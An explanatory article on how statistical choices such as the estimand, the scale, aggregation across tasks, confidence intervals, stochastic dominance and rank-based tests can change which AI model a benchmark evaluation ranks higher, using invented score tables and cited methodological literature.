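# How the choice of statistical method changes AI evaluation results, and how to report it

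## What a statistical method decides in an AI evaluation

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a set of items, such as exam questions, programming tasks or requests for help with something harmful, and scores the responses. A benchmark is a set of items and scoring rules that many evaluators share so that they can compare systems. Developers, regulators and researchers use the scores to claim, for example, that model A is better at mathematics or safer than model B.

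The statistical method is everything an analyst does to the raw scores to reach such a claim. The analyst turns outcomes into numbers, averages them, combines tasks, estimates the uncertainty and sometimes fits a curve. Most of these steps allow more than one defensible choice, so two competent analysts can start from the same results and disagree about which model won.

### From a table of scores to a claim

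The raw results form a long table. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes one with a row per item, condition and score, plus a column for the run if the evaluator ran the test more than once. A condition is most often a model. Repeated runs matter because language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next.

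*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides evaluation into selecting items, scoring each one and aggregating the scores. Ordinary accuracy is the simplest case, which uses every item, scores each one 0 or 1 and averages the scores.

In an invented example, an evaluator sends each of 100 harmful requests five times to each of two models. Ninety of the requests ask for help with harassment and ten ask for help with weapons.

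| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment: attempts that drew help, of 450 | 9 | 45 |
| Weapons: attempts that drew help, of 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Requests that drew help at least once, of 100 | 17 | 10 |

Before anyone can say which model is safer, the analyst has to settle the following, roughly in this order.

1. The estimand, which is the quantity that the analyst wants to estimate. It might be the rate at which each model helps with these 100 requests, or with all requests like them. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a guide to reporting results, favours the wider target: a theoretical average over every question that the evaluator could have asked.
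2. The scale, which turns each response into a number. The table counts help as 1 and refusal as 0. A grader could instead give each response a severity from 0 to 10, and one good answer about weapons might then outweigh a dozen insults.
3. The summary for each model. An analyst who counts attempts finds that model A helps in 3.8% of them and model B in 9.2%, so A looks safer. An analyst who counts the requests that draw help at least once in five tries gets 17% for A and 10% for B, so B looks safer.
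4. The aggregation across tasks. The 3.8% and 9.2% weight harassment nine times as heavily as weapons, only because the evaluator wrote nine times as many harassment requests. With equal weight for the two categories, A's rate is 11% and B's is 6%.
5. The uncertainty estimate. By attempts, A leads by 5.4 percentage points. If the analyst treats all 500 attempts on each model as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about 2.4 to 8.4 points, clear of zero. But suppose that B's 45 lapses on harassment come from nine requests with which it helps every time. Five identical answers to one request are hardly five pieces of evidence. With the request as the unit, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 11.3, and the lead may be nothing. (Both intervals treat the two models' results as independent of each other.)
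6. The fitted model, if there is one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the length of task at which it estimates that a model succeeds half the time; that figure comes from a fitted curve, and METR has reanalysed it under other assumptions.

The numbers in this example were chosen so that the verdict changes easily. A model that was much worse on both kinds of request would still be judged worse under most of these choices.

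### Three reasons why a score might have been different

Sampling uncertainty is how much a result would change with other questions or other runs if the method stayed the same. Anthropic's guide gives the usual calculation, which assumes that the evaluator drew the *n* questions from a large unseen set. If *s* is the standard deviation of the question scores, the standard error of their mean is *s*/√*n*, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, a model that scores 77% has a standard error of about 3 points and an interval from about 71% to 83%.

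A score also depends on how the evaluator ran the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared popular software libraries for running GPQA-Diamond and found that they used different prompts and default randomness settings. When it varied the prompt and randomness for one model, gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has too few questions for that spread to be statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw as much variation without changing the implementation.

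The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions (Epoch AI calls it a scaffold). On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. When a second language model grades the answers, the choice of judge can also change the score.

Method sensitivity is how much a result changes across reasonable analyses of the same data. The best measurements of it come from outside AI. In finance, *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, 2024) reports on 164 teams that tested the same hypotheses on the same data. The spread between teams was sizable, and the participants underestimated it. The working-paper version, *Non-Standard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues), found that the spread was about as large as ordinary standard errors. If the variation between teams and the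 ordinary standard error were equal and independent, an interval covering both would be about 40% wider than the usual one.

It is also hard to tell where such a spread comes from. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that in a comparable 2022 exercise by Breznau and colleagues, the elements the organisers could identify left 95.2% of the variance unexplained. Analyses of AI benchmarks are often simpler than these, so the effect may not be the same size there.

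A confidence interval covers only sampling uncertainty. A 95% level means that if the evaluator repeatedly drew new questions and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The prompt, the judge and the formula stay the same in every repetition, so the interval's width does not reflect how much the result would change if the evaluator had chosen different ones.

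Suppose a lenient judge adds 3 points to the true score, so every interval centres on a value 3 points too high. With 200 questions, the interval is still wide enough to contain the true score most of the time, but with 20,000 it is ten times narrower and almost always misses it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. The coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell as the sample grew.

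Messing restored the coverage to 95% by estimating the variation from judges and prompts and including it. An evaluator can estimate that variation by running several judges and prompts and measuring how much the scores change. The variation from statistical methods can't be estimated in the same way because there is no agreed pool of methods to sample from. Adding more questions also doesn't close the gap between a rate over all attempts and an average over categories. However, an analyst can test another method on the saved table in seconds, whereas testing a new prompt requires new runs of the model.

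### When two reasonable methods disagree

An analysis is reasonable if a competent analyst could defend it for the stated estimand before seeing the result. The estimand has to be stated first because a method that suits one quantity may be useless for another. The timing matters because analysts can defend almost any choice once they have seen the result.

This still leaves much to judgement. In *A traveler's guide to the multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) discuss multiverse analysis, in which an analyst runs every combination of the reasonable choices. They argue that analysts have little guidance on which choices are really arbitrary, and they distinguish alternatives that are equivalent on principle, alternatives that are not, and alternatives whose equivalence is uncertain.

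Some methods differ in procedure but estimate the same quantity. In *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of a technical publication by the US standards institute NIST, plain averages and a regression model gave similar accuracies for the same language models. The regression gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions. If the two had clearly disagreed about the accuracy, at least one would have been wrong because of bias, noise or a false assumption. An analyst can investigate such a disagreement by simulating data with a known true value and checking which method recovers it. Arawjo used such simulations to choose the default methods of the software package evalstats.

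Simulation can't help choose between the two averages in the invented example, because both are correct. The rate over all attempts describes what happens when requests arrive in the proportions of the test set. The average over categories gives weapons requests as much weight as harassment requests. The disagreement between the averages is itself a finding (A is weak on weapons, B on harassment), and more data would only make both numbers more precise. Accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions are also different quantities, and NIST treats them as separate estimands. In either case, the analyst has to say which quantity the claim is about.

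In safety work, researchers often disagree about what is being measured. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% had a contested definition, and "harmlessness" is one of the review's examples. Two analysts of harmlessness may think they are using different methods to measure the same quantity when they are measuring different quantities.

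### Researcher degrees of freedom

Concern about such choices became prominent in psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data "researcher degrees of freedom". One of their examples is the exclusion of reaction times that are too fast to be genuine. In about 30 articles, they found cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among other rules. None of these rules is necessarily incorrect, so a researcher can justify any of them.

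They then simulated data in which no effect existed, so a test at the usual 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of samples. The rate rose to 9.5% when a researcher could measure two correlated outcomes and report either one or their average, to 7.7% when a researcher could add ten observations per condition after a nonsignificant first test, to 11.7% with the option to control for gender, and to 12.6% with the option to drop one of three conditions. With all four options together, 60.7% of samples gave at least one "significant" result. To demonstrate the problem with real data, they ran an experiment with 20 students and reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made the listeners nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040).

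Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, suspected that most researchers run a single test, but make choices that would have been different had the data been different. If *y* is the data, *T* is the test and φ is the analyst's choices of exclusions, transformations and comparisons, then this test is *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). In a preregistered study, the test is *T*(*y*; φ), with φ fixed in advance. In fishing, which Gelman and Loken thought was a misleading picture of what most researchers do, the researcher runs many tests and reports the best, *T*(*y*; φ<sub>best</sub>(*y*)).

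In an AI evaluation, for example, an evaluator might look through the results, notice that half of the weapons requests are badly worded, drop them and run one test. If the model they expected to do better had already been ahead, they might not have noticed the bad wording.

Gelman and Loken argue that analysts can fairly be criticised for what they would have done with data they never had, because the p-value depends on it. A p-value gives the probability of a result at least this extreme in hypothetical repetitions, and that probability depends on what the analyst would have done in each of them. Gelman and Loken add that having many possible analyses would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error.

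How far this applies to AI is debatable. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that fixed test sets and standard metrics constrain people who run ordinary benchmarks, while behavioural experiments on AI agents are more exposed because running one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, under 2,430 specifications, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. But only one of the six things that varied, the handling of outliers, belongs to the analysis. The others, such as the model family and the system prompt, concern how the experimenter ran the test, so the range doesn't measure how sensitive the results are to the statistical method.

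AI agents can also do the analysis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) counts the benchmark and the metric among the choices an analyst makes, and warns that a user can have agents search a large number of specifications and then report one that looks valid in isolation. Reviewers can also use agents to sample other analyses and see how extreme the reported result is.

### How many benchmark papers report any statistics

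Arawjo writes that only 16% of over 400 published AI benchmark papers report any statistics. Both numbers match the review by Bean and colleagues, who started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

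Of these, 16.0% (about 71 papers) "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Elsewhere, the same review describes this figure as the share that did "any statistical testing", which is narrower. Arawjo's phrase "any statistics" is broader than both, since a mean is also a statistic.

The 16% figure is approximate. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement over all the categorical questions was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024 and can miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also covers papers that introduce a benchmark, not the later papers and announcements that use one. These errors are far too small to turn 16% into a majority. Authors who leave out error bars have still chosen a scale, a summary and a way of averaging, and any of these choices can change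 the order of the models in their results table.

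## How the choice of scale changes a comparison

A table of test results can list accuracy, error rates or log-odds. The error rate is 1 minus the accuracy. The log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy, so they are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and infinite at 100%. The choice of scale doesn't change which of two models did better on one test, but it matters when an analyst compares the sizes of gaps or averages several scores.

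### Two improvements and two averages

Suppose that one model improves from 50% to 60% on a test and another improves from 90% to 96%.

| | From 50% to 60% | From 90% to 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 10 points | 6 points |
| New error rate ÷ old error rate | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.98 |

The model that started at 50% gains more in accuracy, but the one that started at 90% gains more in log-odds and removes a larger share of its errors.

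Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% accuracy and another from 90% to 96%. Someone who sends each model 1,000 separate questions should care about accuracy, because the first model now gets 100 more right and the second 60 more. But if each question is one step in a ten-step job, every step has to succeed, and failures are independent, the second improvement matters far more to this user. The first model now finishes 0.6% of jobs instead of 0.1%, while the second finishes 66% instead of 35%.

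On the log-odds scale, two gains are equal if they multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, a log-odds gain of about 0.41, and so does going from 90% to about 93.1%. An analyst who compares gains in log-odds therefore treats these as equally large improvements, but cannot confirm from the scores alone that they are.

Averages can even change the winner. Here are two models, C and D, on two tasks.

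| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean accuracy | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50% | 96% | 73% | 1.59 |
| Model D | 60% | 90% | 75% | 1.30 |

D has the higher mean accuracy, but C has the higher mean log-odds, because C's six-point lead on task 2 equals 0.98 in log-odds and D's ten-point lead on task 1 equals only 0.41. Converting the mean log-odds back to percentages still leaves C ahead, 83% to 79%.

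Log-odds are also infinite at a perfect score, so one task at 100% makes the mean across tasks infinite. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts, but the result then depends on the number of questions. A perfect score on 20 questions becomes 3.7, and a perfect score on 200 becomes 6.0.

### Stevens's scale types

Psychologists argued about such problems long before anyone evaluated a language model. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) suggested resolving the dispute by defining measurement as any assignment of numerals to things according to rules, with different rules producing different types of scale.

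| Type | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

(He also had a nominal type, in which numbers are mere labels, such as those on football shirts.)

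Stevens's test is whether a statistic stays the same under every change in the third column. Later writers used "meaningful" as a technical term for a conclusion that passes. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" fails for Celsius, because 20 and 10 degrees become 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. "This week was hotter on average than last week" passes, because changing the zero or the unit can't reverse the order of two means. On an ordinal scale, cubing every number keeps the middle item in the middle but can reverse the order of two means.

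*Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) gives an example. Two pet owners say they are very satisfied and moderately satisfied with life, and two people without pets say they are moderately dissatisfied and very dissatisfied. If the analyst codes the four answers as 4, 3, 2 and 1, the difference between the groups is not significant in a *t* test (*p* = .106). If the codes are 1002, 1000, 1 and 0, the difference is significant (*p* < .001). Both codings keep the order of the answers, which is all that the answers established. A test that uses only ranks gives *p* = .33 with either coding.

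Accuracy's place among Stevens's types is less obvious. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, point out that percentages fit none of the types. Percentages have fixed ends at 0 and 100, so an analyst can't even add a constant to them.

The scale of a score depends on what the score is taken to measure. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, discusses a researcher who measures hunger by the amount of food an animal eats. The amount of food is on a ratio scale, but as a measure of hunger it is at best ordinal, since the logarithm of the amount would measure hunger just as well. Similarly, an evaluator needs no theory of scales to say that D answered more of these questions correctly, but if D's score stands for mathematical ability, the evaluator usually knows only that more right answers suggest more of it.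 In safety work, as Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) note in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm, and severity grades raise the same difficulty.

### Objections to the rule

Stevens's rule would forbid much ordinary practice if applied strictly, but Stevens himself allowed exceptions. He thought most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal, so means and standard deviations were improper for them. But he gave these calculations "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often led to useful results. He added that the error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are.

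The best-known attack is a two-page parable, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953). A professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. He hears that someone has tampered with the machine, and then the freshmen complain that their numbers are too low. A statistician compares the mean of the freshmen's 1,600 numbers (50.3) with the mean of all the numbers that went into the machine (54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0). The gap of 4 is 10 standard errors (each 16/√1,600 = 0.4). By an inequality that holds for any distribution, chance produces a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The professor protests that nobody may add up football numbers, and the statistician answers that the arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from.

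*A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) argues that the parable is consistent with Stevens's rule, although it looks like a counterexample because the statistician is plainly right about the machine. The shirt numbers are nominal when they identify players, but the statistician uses them to draw a conclusion about how far the machine is biased towards low numbers, and that bias has equal intervals. If someone draws equally from two machines, the mean of the mixture lies halfway between the machines' means, much as equal volumes of warm and cold water settle at the average temperature. The mean is therefore a proper measure of the bias, and the test obeys Stevens's rule.

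This reply works, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the data alone have a scale type. Velleman and Wilkinson had argued something close to this from the opposite side. They describe a raffle at a reception where the organisers handed out numbered tickets in order of arrival and number 126 won. One guest checked her ticket against the winning number, which uses the number only as a label. She then remarked that the room didn't seem to hold 126 people, which uses it as a count. A guest with ticket 56 concluded that he had come too early, which uses only the order. Lord also conceded, in a 1954 follow-up, that a conclusion about an ordinal property needs a method that doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Zand Scholten and Borsboom found that almost nobody cites this follow-up.

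Other critics object that the scale types are too rigid. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the statistician John Tukey, who observed that slightly miscalibrated measurements don't have exactly equal intervals. Treating them as ordinal would discard most of the information they record. Velleman and Wilkinson also cite simulations in which the difference between ordinal and interval data hardly affected standard tests on typical data. Williams's codes of 1002, 1000, 1 and 0 are allowed, but nobody would choose them, and Williams concedes that a researcher may not want to generalise to such a coding.

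Even when measurements are on an interval scale, the choice of scale can change which system does better. Velleman and Wilkinson give the example of measuring either how long a process takes or how fast it goes. Suppose one AI agent finishes two tasks in 2 and 8 minutes and another finishes them in 4 and 5. The second agent has the lower average time, 4.5 minutes against 5, but the first has the higher average speed, 18.75 tasks an hour against 13.5.

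Hand traces much of the disagreement to different theories of what measurement is. On the representational theory, numbers stand for relations between real things. If a geologist ranks ten rocks by which scratches which and numbers them 1 to 10, averages of those numbers mean nothing, because the scratch tests establish only an order. On the operational theory, hardness is whatever the procedure yields, so anyone with the same ten reference rocks can compute the same average and discuss it. Most benchmark scores are operational in this sense, so mean accuracy is a valid measure as long as the claim is only about the benchmark. An analyst who goes on to say that D is the more capable model is also making a representational claim, and should check whether it holds on other, equally defensible scales.

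### Ratios to a reference system

Some quantities, such as cost or running time, have a natural zero, so only their unit is arbitrary. Averaging them can still mislead if the analyst first divides each result by that of a reference system. Analysts do this to keep the largest tasks from dominating the total.

When cost ratios are averaged with the arithmetic mean, the result can depend on which system is the reference. Suppose system X costs $1 on the first task and $10 on the second, while system Y costs $10 and $1. With Y as the reference, X's ratios are 0.1 and 10. Their mean is 5.05, so X appears to cost about five times as much as Y. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 10 and 0.1, so Y appears to cost about five times as much as X.

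*How Not to Lie with Statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommended the geometric mean for results of this kind, which were then mostly computer speeds. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. For X and Y it is √(0.1 × 10) = 1 with either reference. In general, if the systems cost *x*<sub>i</sub> and *y*<sub>i</sub> on task *i* and the reference costs *r*<sub>i</sub>, then dividing the geometric mean of *x*<sub>i</sub>/*r*<sub>i</sub> by the geometric mean of *y*<sub>i</sub>/*r*<sub>i</sub> gives the geometric mean of *x*<sub>i</sub>/*y*<sub>i</sub>, because every *r*<sub>i</sub> cancels. Choosing a reference amounts to choosing a separate unit for each task, so the comparison is scale-invariant even when the units of different tasks change by different factors.

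The geometric mean may still not be what the user wants, because it gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, while the total cost depends on absolute amounts. If X costs 1 on one task and 100 on another, and Y costs 10 and 20, the geometric mean is 10 for X and about 14 for Y, so X looks cheaper. But running each task once costs 101 with X and 30 with Y.

The geometric mean of error rates is also misleading when one of the rates is zero. Suppose one model has error rates of 0% and 20% on two tasks and another has 2% on both. The first model's geometric mean is 0%, the same as if it had made no errors on either task. Analysts sometimes add a small constant to every rate to avoid this, but the choice of constant can then determine which model looks better. Adding 0.1 percentage points gives means of 1.4% for the first model and 2.1% for the second, so the first looks better. Adding 1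 percentage point gives 4.6% and 3.0%, so the second looks better.

The geometric mean protects a comparison only against changes of units. Converting accuracy to error rate is not a change of units, and it reverses the ranking of models C and D from the earlier table. D is better by the geometric mean of accuracies (73%, against 69% for C), but C is better by the geometric mean of error rates (14%, against 20% for D). Luce, a measurement theorist whom Velleman and Wilkinson quote, stated in 1959 that the arithmetic and geometric means are both legitimate on a ratio scale, that only the arithmetic mean is legitimate on an interval scale, and that neither is legitimate on an ordinal scale.

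### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

The most prominent argument about scales in AI was over how scores rise as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as arithmetic, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. This worried some people because a developer who had tested only small models would have no warning of what larger ones could do.

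*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that the scoring rule produced many of the jumps. Under exact-match scoring, an answer earns a point only if every part is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time) and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently. The chance of a fully correct answer is then *p*<sup>10</sup>.

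| Each token right | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

When a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, steady improvement in per-token accuracy looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump. A small test exaggerates this pattern because a model with a low success rate can easily score zero. A model with a true success rate of 0.6% has a better than even chance of getting none of 100 questions right.

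Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models of the GPT-3 family with multiplication and addition problems. When they replaced exact match with the number of token edits needed to correct the answer, the same outputs gave smooth curves. With larger test sets, they found that small models that had seemed to fail completely scored above chance. They also surveyed BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score.

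Taking the logarithm of the exact-match rate only rescales it, turning *p*<sup>10</sup> into 10 × ln *p*. This straightens the curve and can't change the order of the models. Counting edits, by contrast, gives partial credit, so it uses information that exact match discards and could put the models in a different order. In Stevens's terms, the claim that larger models do better needs only an ordinal scale, but the claim that performance jumps needs an interval scale because it compares the sizes of steps.

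Wei replied in a 2023 blog post that exact match is the right measure for many tasks. A person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer like 37 is of little use. The 2022 paper had already noted that exact match might hide gradual progress, but called this an incomplete explanation because sudden gains also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Later work partly supported both sides. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against how well each model predicted text in training, instead of against its size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until that measure passed a threshold, even with continuous metrics. A second paper by Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*,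 found that multiple-choice scores depend on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong options, which is hard to predict from scale.

The original criticism explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. It also doesn't remove the practical worry, because if a product works only when whole answers are right, its users will still experience a jump. A smoother metric helps the developer to the extent that it makes the jump predictable.

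### Conclusions that hold on every increasing scale

An analyst doesn't need to choose a scale when one model's scores beat another's on every scale. This happens under first-order stochastic dominance. Model X dominates model Y if, for every score *t*, the share of X's scores at or below *t* is no larger than the share of Y's: *F*<sub>X</sub>(*t*) ≤ *F*<sub>Y</sub>(*t*).

This holds exactly when X's mean is at least as high as Y's under every increasing scale *u* for which both means exist.

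- Suppose that X dominates Y. Then every quantile of X is at least as high as the same quantile of Y: *q*<sub>X</sub>(*p*) ≥ *q*<sub>Y</sub>(*p*) for each *p* between 0 and 1. An increasing scale preserves the order, so *u*(*q*<sub>X</sub>(*p*)) ≥ *u*(*q*<sub>Y</sub>(*p*)). The average of *u*(*q*<sub>X</sub>(*p*)) over all *p* is the mean of *u*(X), and likewise for Y, so the mean of *u*(X) is at least the mean of *u*(Y).
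- Suppose that X does not dominate Y. Then *F*<sub>X</sub>(*t*) > *F*<sub>Y</sub>(*t*) for some *t*. Take the scale that gives 0 to scores up to *t* and 1 to scores above it. The means are 1 − *F*<sub>X</sub>(*t*) and 1 − *F*<sub>Y</sub>(*t*), so Y's is higher. If the scale has to rise everywhere, add a tiny multiple of a bounded function that does, and Y's mean stays higher.

The analyst can sort two lists of equal length and compare them position by position. Model C's sorted scores are 50 and 96, and model D's are 60 and 90. D is ahead at the first position and C at the second, so neither dominates, and there must be one scale that favours C and another that favours D.

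The guarantee assumes that the analyst applies one scale to all tasks. Systems X and Y from the cost example have the same sorted costs, 1 and 10, so they tie on any common scale. Taking ratios separated them because it rescaled each task differently. When tasks can be rescaled differently, a system is guaranteed not to rank below its rival only if it does at least as well on every task.

Second-order dominance is a weaker condition for analysts who will accept some limits on the scale. It covers every increasing scale that is also concave, meaning that equal steps count for less the higher up they are. The test sorts each list from lowest to highest and compares the running totals. D's totals are 60 and 150 and C's are 50 and 146, so D wins on every such scale. Log-odds can still favour C because, above 50%, they make equal steps count for more the higher up they are.

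*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) applied both conditions to 12 language models, comparing how well they followed instructions on eight automatic metrics and about 5,000 test examples. Strict first-order dominance gave no clear order because the models' quantile curves crossed. This kind of dominance is also hard to establish from a finite sample, since the inequality has to hold at every quantile at once.

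They therefore used a relaxed version, which measures what share of the total squared gap between two models' quantiles comes from quantiles where the supposedly better model is behind. A share of 0 means full dominance. To rank several models, they averaged each model's share over all its rivals.

The relaxation produces a ranking, but without the guarantee. For D against C, the share is 36/(100 + 36), or 0.26, when the scores are accuracies, so D nearly dominates. With log-odds it is 0.85, so C nearly dominates instead. Nitsure and colleagues partly avoid this when they combine metrics by first replacing each score with its position among the pooled scores of all the models. Rescaling a metric then doesn't change the result, though adding or removing a model can.

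A second experiment measured toxicity in five open models from 2023, with about 20,000 prompts and ten completions for each. With all prompts together, the first-order and second-order versions ranked the models identically, with MPT 30B the least toxic and Llama 2 70B the most. Scoring the prompt along with the completion did change the ranking, moving Falcon 40B from fourth place to second.

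## Rank-based and other nonparametric comparisons

When neither model's scores dominate the other's, analysts may still want to decide which model is better in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Many use nonparametric tests, which assume no particular family of distributions. Several of these tests use only the order of the scores, or of the differences between them. Their results can differ from each other and from a comparison of means because the tests address different hypotheses.

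Suppose models A and B answer the same ten items. A beats B by 1 point on nine of them and loses by 20 points on the tenth, so A scores 1.1 points lower on average.

| Test | What it uses | Leans towards | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired *t* test | Mean difference | B | 0.61 |
| Permutation test | Mean difference | B | 1.00 |
| Sign test | Number of items won | A | 0.02 |
| Signed-rank test | Ranks of the differences | A | 0.09 |

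The *t* test, the usual parametric choice, divides the mean difference by its standard error, which gives *t* = −1.1/2.1 = −0.52. Its null hypothesis, the assumption used to calculate the *p*-value, is that the mean difference over all possible items is zero. These ten items can't rule that out. But an analyst who ran only the sign test could report a significant win for the model with the lower average.

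### The sign test

The sign test counts the items on which each model scores higher and ignores ties. Its null hypothesis is that each model is equally likely to win any item that isn't tied, so model A's wins would behave like heads in a series of fair coin tosses. Suppose A wins nine of ten untied items. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, of which 11 have at least nine heads and 11 have at least nine tails, so the two-sided *p*-value is 22/1,024 ≈ 0.02.

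The test assumes that the items are independent but makes no assumption about the size of the differences. Any increasing rescaling of the scores leaves the result unchanged, even if each item is rescaled differently, because the higher score on an item stays higher.

### The signed-rank test

According to *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026), Wilcoxon proposed the signed-rank test in 1945 to simplify calculation before computers were available. The test gives larger differences more weight, but only through their ranks.

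1. Drop the ties and sort the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs. The smallest gets rank 1, and equal differences share their average rank. In the example, the nine differences of 1 get rank 5 each and the difference of 20 gets rank 10.
2. Add up the ranks of the items that each model won. A's total is 45 and B's is 10.
3. Count how many of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways of assigning plus and minus signs give a split at least this uneven. Here 94 of the 1,024 do, so *p* = 0.09.

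A's loss of 20 points therefore counts twice as much as a win of 1 point, instead of 20 times as much.

The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, meaning A is as likely to win by any given margin as to lose by it. This is a stronger claim than a mean difference of zero. The test also assumes that the items are independent.

Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the result. Other increasing rescalings can, because the test ranks differences and a rescaling can change which difference is larger. Suppose models C and D from the earlier table are compared on 24 tasks. On 12 of them D scores 60% and C 50%, and on the other 12 C scores 96% and D 90%. In accuracy, D's leads of 10 points rank above C's leads of 6, and the test favours D with *p* = 0.03. In log-odds, C's leads of 0.98 rank above D's leads of 0.41,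 and the test favours C with *p* = 0.03. The sign test counts 12 wins for each model on both scales.

Several statistics textbooks recommend the signed-rank test for ordinal data, such as severity graded from 1 to 5. Urbano cites a textbook that disagrees, because ranking the differences between scores already treats the scores as having an interval scale.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test on paired scores can use any summary, such as the mean difference. The analyst swaps the two models' scores on each item with probability 1/2, recalculates the summary over all items, and repeats the process many times. The *p*-value is the share of repetitions in which the summary is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

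With few items, a computer can check every possible set of swaps. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this for up to 12 items and samples swaps at random for more. In the ten-item example, the 20-point difference is larger than the nine 1-point differences combined, so the total is always at least 11 points from zero, whatever the signs. The real total is −11, so every set of swaps gives a total at least as far from zero, and *p* = 1.

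The null hypothesis is that the models are exchangeable on each item, meaning that swapping their names would not change the distribution of scores. The items must again be independent. The choice of summary determines which rescalings of the scores leave the result unchanged. If the summary is the mean difference, only changes of unit or zero point do. The procedure becomes the sign test if the summary is the number of items won, and the signed-rank test if it is the rank totals.

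### McNemar's test for pass/fail items

McNemar's test compares two models on items that each can only pass or fail. Here is an invented result for 200 questions.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 120 | 20 |
| A wrong | 10 | 50 |

Suppose models A and B answer the same 200 questions, with accuracies of 70% and 65%. McNemar's test ignores the 170 questions on which they agree. Of the other 30, A alone passes 20 and B alone passes 10. If the two models have the same accuracy, which is the null hypothesis, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 20–10 has probability 0.10. The exact version of McNemar's test is the sign test applied to passes and failures. It gives the same result on any scale that puts a pass above a failure.

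Pairing helps here. An analyst who compared 70% with 65% as if the models had answered different questions would get *p* = 0.29.

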